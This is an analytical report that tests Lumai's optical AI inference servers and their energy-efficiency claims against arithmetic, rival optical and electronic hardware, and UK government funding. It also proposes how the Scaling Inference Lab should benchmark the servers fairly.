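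If attention stays digital, the share of the arithmetic done optically shrinks as the prompt gets longer. In Llama 70B, the multiplications in attention make up about 4% of the arithmetic for a 4,096-token prompt and 23% for a 32,768-token prompt. For the longer prompt, the gain could not exceed about 4.3 times unless the digital processor were more efficient than a GPU. Lumai's strongest selling point is long prompts, so it matters which parts of attention Iris can do optically.

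### What a 16-fold gain would require

The newest claim is that Iris, paired with silicon for decode, is at least 16 times as energy-efficient per inference as a system made only of silicon. If the energy for decode stays the same, prefill must have used at least 15/16, or 94%, of the original energy. That minimum assumes that optical prefill uses nothing. For more realistic improvements, the share has to be higher:

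| Improvement in prefill | Share of original energy that prefill must have used |
|---|---|
| 10 times | No share is high enough |
| 20 times | 98.7% |
| 28 times (Tetra's target against Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit) | 97.2% |
| 50 times | 95.7% |

The tenfold result from Lumai's own tests therefore cannot produce a 16-fold gain on its own, whatever the workload. The larger figure may describe a future server. It may also include a saving in decode, if the silicon beside Iris is more efficient than the silicon in the baseline. That saving would have to be large. If prefill and decode used equal energy in the baseline and prefill improved tenfold, decode would have to improve 40-fold for the overall gain to reach 16-fold.

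An example with Llama 70B shows which workloads could come close. It assumes that Blackwell Ultra GPUs run at their peak rates with 8-bit numbers and serve 100 users at once, each with a prompt of 4,096 tokens. Prefill, not counting attention, takes 28 microseconds per token, or 115 milliseconds for the prompt. Each token of the answer takes 171 microseconds of GPU time, of which 87 are the user's share of reading the weights and 84 are for reading the cache. If the GPUs draw the same power in both phases, each phase's share of the time is also its share of the energy.

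| Length of answer | Prefill's share of energy | Total gain if prefill improves 10 times | Total gain if prefill improves 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 97% | 7.9 | 20.6 |
| 200 tokens | 77% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 40% | 1.56 | 1.65 |

In this example, prefill uses at least 94% of the energy only if the answer is 45 tokens or shorter, or about one answer token for every 90 prompt tokens. If the GPUs ran at half their peak arithmetic speed, which is common, the limit would be an answer of about 90 tokens.

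Some services take in a lot of data and put out a short result. A program might read a contract and return a date, sort customers' messages into categories, or check whether a document breaks a rule. Recommendation systems, which Guo mentioned to Nenni as a good use for Lumai's technology, also tend to work this way. For such services, a large saving is plausible if the optics perform as promised.

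Ordinary chat, writing and programming usually produce answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their energy gains would fall well short of 16 times. For a 1,000-token answer, even optical prefill that used no energy would cut total energy by a factor of only 1.67. Models that reason at length before answering would gain even less, because their reasoning is also generated during decode. A claim of "at least" 16 times per inference cannot hold for this kind of work if decode is unchanged.

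### The figures of $100 trillion and 1,000 gigawatts

According to the November release, AI needs new hardware because meeting the ambition of "even just one leading AI lab" with conventional chips would cost $100 trillion within five years and require more than 1,000 gigawatts (GW) of additional power. The release presents these figures as estimates but names no source.

Lumai had used both figures since at least 17 June, when Guo wrote that frontier AI companies projected a roughly 1,000-fold increase in "effective compute" over five years. He did not name the companies or explain how he converted the increase to dollars and gigawatts. Burr repeated the figures in several posts, and Lumai used them again in its September release. All of these applied the increase to "frontier AI companies" in general, but by November it was applied to a single laboratory, with the same totals.

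A laboratory that uses 1 GW today and needs 1,000 times as much computing would need 1,000 GW if its hardware never became more efficient. At $100 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $100 trillion. That price per gigawatt is high. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on about 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt.

The assumption of constant efficiency is a bigger problem. Researchers generally count gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware in "effective compute", so a 1,000-fold increase does not require 1,000 times as many chips. Even at the rate of improvement that Anderson and colleagues cited, digital hardware would become about 5 times as efficient in five years, which would reduce the release's 1,000 GW to about 190 GW. If better algorithms reduced it by another factor of ten, the total would be about 19 GW, which is still a huge amount of power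 for one company.

A single laboratory that drew 1,000 GW continuously would use about nine times as much electricity as the International Energy Agency forecast for all the world's data centres in 2030. The agency expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours that year, an average of 108 GW. In its launch release, Lumai cited the agency's prediction that data centres' electricity demand would double by 2030.

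Lumai's servers would not close such a gap either. Even if Iris cut the energy and cost of all inference to a tenth, the laboratory in the release would still need 100 GW and $10 trillion.

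## Optical computers already installed, and their electronic rivals

Lumai's deployment was called a "world first" in the November release, but companies had already made that claim about at least two other optical processors in working computing centres. One of those processors, like Lumai's, used free-space optics.

### LightOn, Q.ANT and Lightelligence

LightOn (2021), a French start-up, says its optical processor first ran in a data centre in 2017. Clarke's *Startup integrates optical processing within data center* describes the machine and LightOn's partnership with OVH, a commercial cloud provider. A laser lit a micromirror device that encoded the inputs as ones and zeros. The light then passed through a lens and a scattering material, and a camera recorded the result. The Next Platform reported that researchers could use a prototype through an OVH server that also had an ordinary processor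 and a GPU.

The scattering material did the multiplying by spreading light from each mirror to every pixel of the camera at different strengths, so it acted as an enormous table of weights. The weights were random and fixed. That suits some jobs, such as compressing data while keeping similar items close together, but the material cannot hold the weights of a trained language model.

According to Pires, in *EU Announces World's First Integration of a Photonic Co-Processor in HPC*, LightOn's machine reached 1.5 quadrillion operations per second on 30 watts, with up to 1,900 matrix-vector multiplications per second. Together, these rates imply a matrix of roughly 400 billion weights. The machine's peak efficiency is 50 TOPS/W, about 14 times the Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit figure, but that matters little for language models if the weights are fixed.

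Clarke reports that in one test, on adapting a trained network to a new task, the machine was six times as fast as a GPU-based system and had "five times greater energy efficiency", and that this amounts to 30 times less power. These figures are consistent only if the machine drew a fifth of the power for a sixth of the time, in which case the 30-fold saving would be in energy, not power.

In 2021 LightOn installed a unit in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and called this a "world-first integration of a computing photonic device" in high-performance computing. Selected researchers were to use it for work including satellite images and language processing, according to TechRadar's *This powerful supercomputer can now run on light instead of electric current*.

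Four years later Q.ANT, a German maker of photonic chips, made nearly the same claim. InsideHPC's *Q.ANT* (2025) quotes the company's announcement, which called its delivery to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich the "first integration of an analog photonic co-processor" in an operational supercomputing centre. This installation was also a trial, though Q.ANT may have meant that Jean Zay was only a pilot. Q.ANT described successive evaluation phases, beginning with the choice of benchmarks. Converge Digest lists classifying satellite and aerial images as the first applications.

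The centre received second-generation processors in March 2026. In Photonics Online's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026), Q.ANT reports that, compared with its first generation, the new processors are more than 50 times as fast at matrix multiplication and 25 times as fast on ResNet-18, a small image network, and use a sixth of the energy for typical workloads. These comparisons do not show whether the processors beat a GPU. Q.ANT also says photonic designs "can enable" power savings of up to 90 times, but does not present this as a result from the centre.

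If matrix multiplication became 50 times faster and everything else stayed the same, a 25-fold overall gain implies, by Amdahl's law, that the other steps took about 2% of the original running time. Those steps would take about half of the new running time, so even infinitely fast optics could only double the speed again.

Dieter Kranzlmüller, the centre's chairman, said in March that the evaluation was running under "real production workloads". Quantum Zeitgeist's *Q.ANT’s Photonic Chip Achieves 30× Efficiency for Matrix Operations* reports that a few months later Q.ANT ran an image generator and a recurrent network, an older design for sequences of data. The company called this the first time complex, production-relevant AI had run on its hardware. Both statements can be true if the earlier workloads were simple. Neither statement refers to a language model.

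Lightelligence, based in Shanghai, has also sold optical computing products, but it makes several kinds of card. According to KrASIA, OptiHummingbird uses light for a network inside the chip, while Pace 2 is a hybrid computing card. *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* (Wheeler, 2022) describes the first Pace, which had a 64-by-64 optical array, as a proof of concept. Lightelligence said the card solved an Ising problem, a standard model from physics, 117 times as fast as an Nvidia RTX 3080, a gaming GPU. The company chose that problem because it needed far less software than AI inference would.

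### How much of "world first" holds

The sentence in Photonics Online could literally mean only that nobody had deployed Lumai's own technology before. Most readers will take it as a broader claim, and the broader readings are false.

| Version of the claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| First optical processor in a data centre | No: LightOn, 2017 |
| First free-space optical processor in a commercial data centre | No: LightOn at OVH, by 2018 |
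| First optical processor to run AI inference in a working computing centre | No: Q.ANT at the Leibniz centre |
| First free-space optical inference servers in a commercial data centre | Doubtful: LightOn's machine did part of the work in some AI tasks at OVH |
| First free-space optical servers to run large language models in a commercial data centre | Possibly |

The last version has no known counterexample. LightOn's machine doesn't qualify because its weights are fixed, and the Leibniz centre doesn't because it is a public research facility whose optical processors use chips. Lumai's launch claim for Nova, in *A first for optical compute* (2026), is similarly narrow.

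Even so, the claim cannot be settled yet. Lumai has offered Nova for evaluation since April, and a customer may have put one in a commercial data centre without announcing it. ARIA would then be only the first to announce one. The Lab's servers also have to be running before they can count as the first.

### From computing with light to connecting chips

LightOn no longer concentrates on optical processors. According to LuxProvide's *LIGHTON*, it has focused since 2020 on building and selling language models. Other companies still use optics, but for different purposes than before.

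When Lightmatter presented its photonic processor in April 2025, it called the work a look ahead in an added foreword. The company wrote that "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips" and that it was fully committed to that problem. Its products at an industry summit in October 2026 were optical connections and the lasers for them (Photonics Online, *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server*, 2026).

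杨 (2026), in *曦智科技上市后首次半年报*, reports that Lightelligence had revenue of 79.8 million yuan in the first half of 2026, with 60.7 million from interconnects and 19.1 million from optical computing. 张 (2026), in *光互连点燃业绩爆点 曦智科技上半年收入激增284% NPO有望推升盈利中枢*, describes the pattern as interconnects first and computing afterwards, and attributes this to electrical wiring nearing its limits in bandwidth, power and delay as AI clusters grow to tens of thousands of chips.

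Lightelligence's revenue from optical computing was 4.1 times as high as a year earlier, and its revenue from interconnects was 3.8 times as high. Its interim results on HKEXnews list a third Pace as in development. But optical chips make up less than 0.5% of the market for AI inference chips in mainland China, according to China Daily (2026), which also cites a consultancy's forecast of 20% by 2040, though forecasts that far ahead are unreliable.

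Connecting chips with light is also easier than calculating with it. A basic optical link carries ones and zeros, so the receiver only has to distinguish bright from dark, whereas a machine that calculates with 8-bit precision has to distinguish 256 levels. A link can also replace a copper cable without any change to the AI model. Optical links already have a market. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that Lambda, a cloud company, has used optical switches to connect more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec for production work.

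In their 2026 survey of AI hardware, Patel and Singh conclude that companies pursuing optical computation "found their nearest market in optical communication". They think the reasons are physical as well as commercial: noise limits precision, converters use most of the energy, and it is hard to fit a large model's weights onto a photonic chip. There is also no practical optical memory, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for data from electronic memory. They place optical computing for the largest language models "firmly in the research stage".

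That judgement fits the sales record, but parts of it apply less to Lumai. The objection about memory is strongest for decode, and Patel and Singh describe prefill as limited by arithmetic. Most of their section on photonics concerns chips, and its one sentence on free-space optics describes stacks of passive layers with fixed patterns, a different design from Lumai's. The objections about precision and converters apply fully to Iris.

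### Where the new money is going

SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026) reports that Olix, one of the two other companies in the British government's December contracts, raised $312 million in August at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Olix's machine does its arithmetic electronically and uses light only to carry data between chips, through a large number of relatively slow channels, so the funding round doesn't show that investors have returned to optical computing. Olix's DX-1 chip, which is still in development, is for decode and keeps the model in SRAM, a fast memory on the chip itself.

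Olix is therefore closer to a partner for Lumai than a rival, since a decode machine needs something to do the prefill. Investors have put far more into companies that connect chips with light than into those that calculate with it. The largest recent round in the table went to Lumilens, an interconnect start-up that Dina (2026) covered in August in *Lumilens leaves stealth at $5.5bn to fix AI's wiring problem*.

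| Company | Main use of light | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Connecting chips | $850 million in total by October 2025 |
| Lumilens | Connecting chips | More than $700 million, reported August 2026 |
| Olix | Connecting chips | $312 million, August 2026 |
| Q.ANT | Computing | €62 million, 2025 |
| Lumai | Computing | More than $10 million, April 2025 |

Funding reflects what investors expect, and they may be wrong about optical computing. But it also affects a company's chance of success, because a company with $10 million can afford fewer failed designs than one with $312 million.

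### Was matrix size the problem?

Lumai explains this record by arguing that earlier companies used too much energy on conversion because they could fit only small matrices on a chip. It says free-space optics removes that limit.

Lumai's tile is 2,048 wide, so it does 32 times as many operations per conversion as Pace's array and 16 times as many as one of Lightmatter's 128-wide cores. This is the main reason to expect Lumai to be more energy-efficient than the chip companies were.

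LightOn's history weakens Lumai's case against photonic chips. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021) makes a similar case, that such chips can handle only small signals, and describes a free-space machine that accepts inputs up to a million numbers wide. Customers could use LightOn's machine as a rack-mounted unit, but the company still moved to another business. Small matrices therefore cannot be the whole reason optical processors have failed to find a market.

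Users could not set the weights in LightOn's machine. They can in Lumai's, as Nova's runs of Llama show, but the slow reloading described earlier then replaces width as the limit.

Lightmatter said it changed direction to serve a market where customers had an urgent problem. That reason is also unrelated to matrix size, and a better optical multiplier would not have made that market smaller.

### Electronic competition for prefill

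Lumai's argument for specialised prefill hardware also applies to electronic chips. Prefill needs comparatively little memory bandwidth, so a designer can leave out the expensive high-bandwidth memory that GPUs carry. The shortage of this memory makes leaving it out more attractive, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

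Nvidia announced a prefill chip, Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It uses cheaper graphics memory, and Nvidia planned to release it at the end of 2026. In the same month, Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, with release planned for early 2026. These plans may have changed since. If either chip is now in commercial service, Burr's statement that no purpose-built prefill processor is in use is out of date. Separating prefill from decode does not require optics, so Lumai has to show that optical hardware is better than silicon designed for prefill, which is harder than beating a general-purpose GPU.

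Operators can also separate the phases by buying chips for decode and leaving prefill to their GPUs. SiliconANGLE lists Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX among existing processors designed for decode. Like Olix's planned chip, it has a lot of SRAM. If prefill uses 40% of the capacity of a group of GPUs and decode moves to other chips, the same GPUs can process up to 2.5 times as many prompts. That extra prefill capacity gives the operator less reason to buy an optical server.

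Over the longer term, efficient decode chips could help Lumai by increasing prefill's share of the energy used. In the earlier Llama example with a 1,000-token answer, prefill took 40% of the energy, and making it ten times as efficient cut total energy by a factor of 1.56. If a decode chip halved the energy for decode, prefill would take 57% of what remained, and the same tenfold improvement would cut that remaining energy by a factor of about 2.1.

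Lower precision is the third source of competition, and the only one that needs no new kind of machine. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits mainly helps decode, because it reduces the data read from memory. Speeding up prefill requires rounding the inputs as well, so that the chip can multiply low-precision numbers together. Inputs are harder to round. Patel and Singh note that in models with more than about 6.7 billion weights, a few positions in the input vectors often hold values around a hundred times as large as the rest. An 8-bit scale from −128 to 127 that fits those values rounds the typical ones to about −1, 0 or 1, which destroys most of their information.

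One remedy, SmoothQuant, shrinks the inputs at those positions and enlarges the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the products unchanged. Another, LLM.int8(), calculates those positions separately at higher precision. Lumai could use both, because SmoothQuant changes only the numbers and Iris has a digital processor beside the optics that could do the separate calculations for LLM.int8().

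In principle, optical computers gain more than electronic chips from using fewer bits per number. Moving from 8 bits to 4 triples the peak speed of a Blackwell Ultra GPU, while under Zhu and colleagues' formula it cuts a converter's power consumption to a sixteenth. Lightmatter called the move towards 4-bit arithmetic a significant opportunity for photonics. But an optical tile adds noise to every sum, which may prevent it from using 4-bit numbers as freely as GPUs do.

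### The silicon of 2029

Lumai's target of 100 TOPS/W is for Tetra, a server due in 2029. Buyers will compare it with whatever else is on sale that year. Chip makers now release new accelerators roughly every year, so Nvidia, Google, Amazon and several start-ups will probably each have replaced their current chips two or three times by then.

The 50 TOPS/W of LightOn's optical machine in 2021 was about 32 times the 8-bit efficiency of the A100, the leading GPU at the time, but it is only twice Rubin's 4-bit efficiency. The two GPU figures are at different precisions, and both comparisons favour LightOn because its machine uses one-bit inputs. Even so, most of its lead disappeared within about five years because GPUs improved and its own efficiency did not.

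Lumai has also chosen prefill, the phase in which GPUs have improved faster. Patel and Singh calculate that peak 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory speed rose about fourfold. Prefill benefits from the faster arithmetic, while decode benefits mostly from the faster memory.

GPUs have gained efficiency more slowly than speed, which favors Lumai. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and the B200 at about 1,000, so the sevenfold gain in speed over four to five years was only a 2.8-fold gain in operations per joule. Much of the rest of the recent improvement in GPUs came from using shorter numbers, which can't shrink much below 4 bits. If silicon improves at this slower rate, its efficiency will roughly double by 2029, and Tetra's fourfold advantage over Rubin at 4 bits would shrink to about twofold. The earlier estimate of a 1.5-fold advantage assumed a faster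 rate, at which silicon would gain almost another 40% for each year Tetra is delayed.

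## How the Scaling Inference Lab will test the servers

In 2024 ARIA launched the Scaling Compute research programme to find out whether new kinds of hardware could make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper to run. Lumai's main promise is about power rather than cost. Even if Iris did cut the total cost of ownership to a tenth, another factor of 100 would have to come from elsewhere.

ARIA began the programme with 12 projects. Some looked for new ways to calculate, some for better ways to move data between chips, and others developed software to predict a system's speed, power and cost before anyone builds it. The programme had nearly £50 million at that stage, according to Data Phoenix's *Fractile received a £5m award from the UK's Advanced Research Invention Agency*, and ARIA now puts its budget at nearly £100 million. Fractile's project was to multiply vectors by matrices with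 analogue electronic circuits inside the memory. Lumai performs the same operation with light.

Two difficulties changed the programme's direction. Commercial hardware was improving so fast that by early 2025 ARIA was describing its comparisons as "moving targets", and it began to update them continuously. It also found that a gain in one component could disappear or grow in a complete system. Faster arithmetic, for example, barely speeds up decode. But a chip that uses less power may let an operator fit more servers into a rack with a fixed electricity supply, which could be worth more than the electricity saved.

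The Lab is meant to measure such effects. ARIA committed £50 million and the business department committed £20 million, which the government raised to £25 million on 8 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). CommonAI selects the partners, and its own engineers build and run the racks. The Lab is still recruiting a director, whose job will include settling its governance and long-term funding.

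ARIA pays for integrating and testing each system, and partners must match this funding with money or technical work on their own technology. Lumai is presumably contributing servers, engineers' time or both, but the terms of its agreement do not appear to be public.

Each rack, which ARIA calls a "structured pilot", combines one unproven technology with otherwise conventional parts, so if the rack does better or worse than expected, the new technology is the likely reason. Outside users run AI models on the rack, and the Lab compares the whole system with commercial products. ARIA plans a new rack every six months.

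### The other three clusters

Cluster 1, built with Quettaflop AI, will test whether cheap commodity GPUs and older models can still do useful inference through pipeline parallelism. In this method, each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine. Llama 70B has 80 layers, so eight machines could hold ten each. At one byte per number, each would pass on only 8,192 bytes per token, which an ordinary network can carry easily. But every token must still go through all eight machines in turn, so a single user gets no faster answers, and each machine is idle about seven-eighths of the time unless it has other requests to process.

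If the method works, Lumai will find it harder to compete on cost, because second-hand GPUs are cheap. The method is less of a threat on power consumption, because older GPUs use more energy per operation.

Callosum is the partner for Cluster 2, which combines different kinds of accelerator and assigns each the work it does best. Callosum's software might also help pair Iris with decode chips, but ARIA has not described any link between the two clusters.

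Cluster 3 connects AMD processors through Oriole's optical network, PRISM, which replaces electronic switches with light paths that can change within nanoseconds. Oriole Networks says in *Oriole to Deploy World's First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (2026) that PRISM cuts the power used by the network's core by 81% and reduces the time GPUs spend idle from 60% to less than 1%. GPUs that were busy 99% of the time instead of 40% would do about 2.5 times as much work. But that could happen only if waiting for the network caused nearly all the idleness, and in decode a GPU's arithmetic units often wait for the GPU's own memory. The power saving applies only to the network's core, so if the core used 5% of a cluster's electricity, an 81% cut would save about 4% of the total.

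Oriole's chief executive, James Regan, said in the same release that "the data proves this is already driving performance increases", but the company did not include the data. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* attributes the claims about idle time to Oriole and adds no measurements.

The Cabinet Office said on 8 December that the Lab "is already running real workloads on British hardware", without naming a cluster or giving any results. ARIA's programme page lists the partners for all four clusters but gives no measurements. The Lab has therefore set little precedent for how much detail it will publish about Lumai's servers.

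### What is known about the optical cluster

Public information about Cluster 4 comes mostly from the November release in Photonics Online, and much of the plan has to be inferred.

| | Public information | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | Guo called it a "multi-node system" | At least two |
| Site | A commercial data centre | Probably Kao Data's, as it hosts the Lab |
| Models | "Real workloads", not named | Perhaps Llama 8B and 70B, which Nova already runs |
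| Surroundings | Standard power, cooling and racks | No special room or vibration-isolated table |
| Comparison | "Alongside today's systems" | GPUs, of an unknown generation |
| Start and end dates | None announced | See below |

Some results in 2027 seem plausible, though the Lab's schedule allows only a rough guess. The Lab launched in February 2026, and if it finished one rack every six months in numerical order, the fourth would be ready in early 2028. But it announced all four partners within about nine months, so it probably works on several racks at once. Iris Nova is also already available for evaluation, which should shorten the wait.

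It is also unclear what the Lab will publish. Lewis promised to test the technology "openly and independently", but "openly" could mean publishing full power records or only a short summary. The Lab also uses "open" to describe its hardware and software interfaces. It would be more useful for the Lab to commit, before the servers are switched on, to publishing specific measurements.

### Choosing the right comparison

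Lumai compares Iris, paired with silicon for decode, with systems made only of silicon. This changes two things at once, because separating prefill from decode can improve performance even without optics. Three systems would be enough to tell the effects apart:

| System | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| A | GPUs | The same GPUs |
| B | GPUs | Separate GPUs |
| C | Iris | Separate GPUs, as in B |

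The difference between systems A and B is the gain from separating the phases, and the difference between B and C is the gain from optical computing. If the Lab pairs Iris with a specialised decode chip, system B needs that chip too. Otherwise Lumai could get credit for another company's hardware.

The GPUs also need good software. Doubleword, a British start-up, tripled the efficiency of inference on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). A comparison with poorly tuned GPUs could therefore show a threefold gain for Iris that did not come from its optics.

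Tuning can also go too far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a continuous benchmark called InferenceX, warns that companies often submit software that is built for a particular test and does not reflect real use. The Lab could let both sides tune their systems on public examples and then measure the systems on requests that neither side has seen.

### Accuracy and response time

All the systems should run the same model, and each may use the shortest number format that meets a minimum accuracy, measured against a 16-bit digital run. This is fairer than requiring the same format for every system, because a GPU could use 4-bit arithmetic if its answers were accurate enough, and Iris could not gain an advantage from a GPU running at unnecessarily high precision.

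The accuracy test has to be large. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the typical random error in its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A test score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with 200 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. A small test could easily miss a loss of one or two points, and a loss of that size would matter to many customers. Some of the questions should need long answers, because errors from optical prefill stay in the key-value cache throughout decode.

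Response time matters because any operator can improve efficiency by making users wait while it collects a larger batch. Iris probably benefits more from this than a GPU does. The fastest tile in the earlier example needed about a hundred long prompts at once to stay fully busy. If ten prompts arrived each second, collecting a hundred would take ten seconds. An efficiency figure measured this way would be accurate, but it wouldn't apply to a chat service.

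The Lab should therefore set two limits, one on the wait for the first token and one on the gap between later tokens. For example, 95% of users might have to see the first token within two seconds. Only answers that met both limits would count. The Lab could repeat the test with looser limits for overnight jobs, where a long wait does no harm.

### Energy at the wall

The most useful single result would be the electricity used per acceptable answer:

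*E* = *c* × *P* × *T* / *n*

Here *P* is the average power the whole rack draws, *T* is the length of the test in seconds, and *n* is the number of answers that met the limits. The factor *c* accounts for the building's cooling and power losses. If a rack averages 10 kilowatts for an hour, *c* is 1.2 and 36,000 answers meet the limits, each of those answers takes 1,200 joules.

Measuring the whole rack matters because Lumai's hybrid design still relies on digital hardware. If the host processor and memory use a fifth of a GPU server's energy, replacing the GPUs with an optical engine that needs a tenth of their energy would make the whole server only 3.6 times as efficient.

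Cooling can distort a comparison of power use in either direction. Lumai says its servers need no liquid cooling, so they presumably rely on fans. A measurement at the server's plug includes the fans inside it but usually not the pumps and chillers used for liquid cooling, so it could favour a liquid-cooled GPU. Measuring only the processors leaves out the fans too, which could favour Iris. Counting all the electricity used for computing and cooling avoids both problems.

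The test also has to include quiet periods. If a server draws 1,000 watts when busy and 600 when idle, and is busy half the time, it uses 60% more energy per answer than it would at constant full load. An optical server might have high idle power if its lasers and converters have to stay on to keep a steady temperature. Running the test for several full days, with traffic that rises and falls as in a real service, would show how much idle power adds to the energy used per answer.

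The electricity bill depends on a server's average power, but the number of servers a site can hold depends on how much power the operator must reserve for each one's peak. SemiAnalysis' *Public data API* tells users to keep measured power separate from estimates based on reserved power. The Lab should publish both average and peak power, especially since Lumai's promised 90% cut in "data-centre power" could refer to either.

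### The whole answer, across many kinds of work

A test that stopped at the first token would leave out decode, which Iris does not improve, and the transfer of the key-value cache between the two machines. For a 4,096-token prompt in Llama 70B, the cache is about 671 million bytes at one byte per number and would take about 54 milliseconds to send over a 100-gigabit link. The result should include that delay and the energy used by the network. The Lab can still report prefill separately to help engineers see where a gain came from.

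Testing at a single prompt length would be misleading. Iris would score poorly on short prompts, very long ones would shift much of the work to attention, and a length chosen in between could make Iris look better than it is. Testing every combination of four prompt lengths, three answer lengths and three levels of traffic would take 36 runs. At an hour each, that is a day and a half per system, a small part of a six-month project. Operators could then look up the results for the combination closest to their own work.

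Agents need a separate test because they keep reusing the cache. AgentX, a benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, replays the same recorded sessions of AI agents writing software on each system. The sessions include many turns, pauses, shared opening text and several agents working in parallel. AgentX would be a hard but relevant test for Lumai, which expects agents to increase demand for prefill.

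### Weeks of use, and the price

Published drift measurements cover only hours, so the Lab should run the servers for weeks, repeat the accuracy test every day, and record all the time lost to recalibration and repairs. The record should include visits by Lumai's engineers, because an ordinary customer would not have them on hand.

Even if no server failed during the trial, the lab would learn little about how long the servers last. Statisticians often use the "rule of three" when no failures occur, which puts the true failure rate below 3 divided by the time observed, with 95% confidence. Four servers running for 12 weeks give 48 server-weeks, so the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 16 weeks per server. After a 26-week trial, it could still be as high as one every 35 weeks or so, whereas data-centre operators normally keep servers for years.

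Finally, the Lab needs a price for the servers because ARIA's programme is about cost. Lumai may supply them as part of its matched contribution, in which case the Lab's cost would not show what a customer would pay. The Lab could ask Lumai for a binding price for a stated number of servers and use it to calculate the cost per million tokens.

### How independent the test can be

ARIA backs this project and, through CommonAI, also tests it. Suraj Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's Scaling Compute, said in Lumai's April launch release that the company was "leading the charge" in optical computing. Lewis called Lumai's machine the "most mature" one, which suggests that ARIA looked at several. But a mature machine is not necessarily efficient, and ARIA does not appear to have published the comparison.

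The Lab also has two jobs that can conflict. In its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for this policy, wanted the Lab to evaluate new hardware and also to showcase it to cloud companies and leading AI developers. A harsh report would be useful as an evaluation but would make the hardware harder to showcase. It might also discourage future partners, who have to contribute their own money or work.

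There are still reasons to expect a reasonably honest result. ARIA exists to fund risky ideas, so a failed trial would embarrass it less than it would an investor with one company to sell. ARIA has also backed competing approaches, including Fractile's. The Lab's value to its later partners depends on whether customers believe its measurements.

Lumai's chief executive has already said that the project "validates our roadmap", so readers would have good reason to distrust the results if the Lab let Lumai approve them before publication.

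The Lab could publish its test plan in advance, release the raw power and timing records, and invite an outside group to repeat the main measurements, all of which would help more than general assurances of independence. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* offers such tests for single servers, racks and clusters, covering speed, delay, cost and power. The government is spending £9.8 million on the AIRR Foundry, a supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate hardware on real AI work. The Foundry could be a second site for the test.

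### Why the government is paying

The Lab is part of the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, which brings together more than £1.1 billion of public and private money. DSIT published the plan on 8 June 2026, under Keir Starmer's government, and the present government has continued it.

DSIT argued that limited supplies of computing power and the energy to run it are holding back AI, and that a few large companies control most of the hardware. British start-ups have promising designs, but many struggle to pay for turning a prototype into a product, and DSIT did not expect the market to solve this.

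Ferris of CommonAI says Britain has to build its AI computing "within the power it has". With the 1.56-fold energy gain from the earlier Llama example, a site with a fixed grid connection could serve about 56% more users. That would be valuable, although much less than the tenfold increase that a 90% cut in power implies.

Lumai is involved in two easily confused procurement schemes. One is the Advance Market Commitment, through which the government agrees to buy new hardware early. It began in November 2025 with £100 million. Lumai welcomed it in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) and said its system could deliver up to 50 times more computing for the same energy, five times the gain it later reported from its own tests. DSIT raised the scheme to £150 million in June and planned to award the money that summer, but the contracts with Lumai,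 Fractile and OLIX came only in December.

The other is a research and development scheme run by Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund for AI companies. In September, ARIA gave its size as £100 million and said the Lab had partnered with it. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* now puts it at up to £180 million and lists more efficient public computing as one of four initial challenges. Lumai was not among the first two winners. One of them, Doubleword, won £2 million over 18 months to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

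Lumai's servers will go into the AI Research Resource supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* describes this machine as a general-purpose "spine" from an established supplier, with several modules of specialised inference hardware attached. The £750 million budget includes £400 million for specialised chips, £250 million of which will be spent after the first contracts. Lumai's servers will therefore be a small part of a mixed system, and researchers will still have the spine if the servers perform poorly.

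### Objections to the spending

The government has bought Lumai's servers before testing them in its own laboratory. DSIT's plan sets out four stages for a new technology: develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. Lumai already has a contract for the deploy stage, but the Lab has not yet reported on the demonstrate stage. The department also quickly accepted the company's account. In June it wrote that Lumai's approach "is delivering improvements in performance and energy efficiency" over conventional silicon, although DataCentreNews UK had noted that Lumai's launch announcement included no independent benchmarking.

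A small company may, however, need a firm order before it can raise money and build enough machines for a serious trial. In Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*, Oriole similarly welcomes the government's new role as a customer because it creates real demand, though Oriole itself stands to benefit. The Lab's results could also arrive before the supercomputer's first phase starts. Whether the government could then reduce or change its order depends on contract terms that do not appear to be public.

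The money could also have bought proven equipment. The three companies' £146.8 million is about $200 million at the exchange rate in Oriole's June release. That would pay for roughly 4 megawatts of conventional AI data centre at $50 billion per gigawatt, the cost of OpenAI's 2025 plans, and researchers could use it without waiting for new technology to mature. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects the three contracts to create 450 jobs, or one for every £326,000. That would be expensive for a jobs programme, but the government also gets the hardware and may gain a successful domestic supplier.

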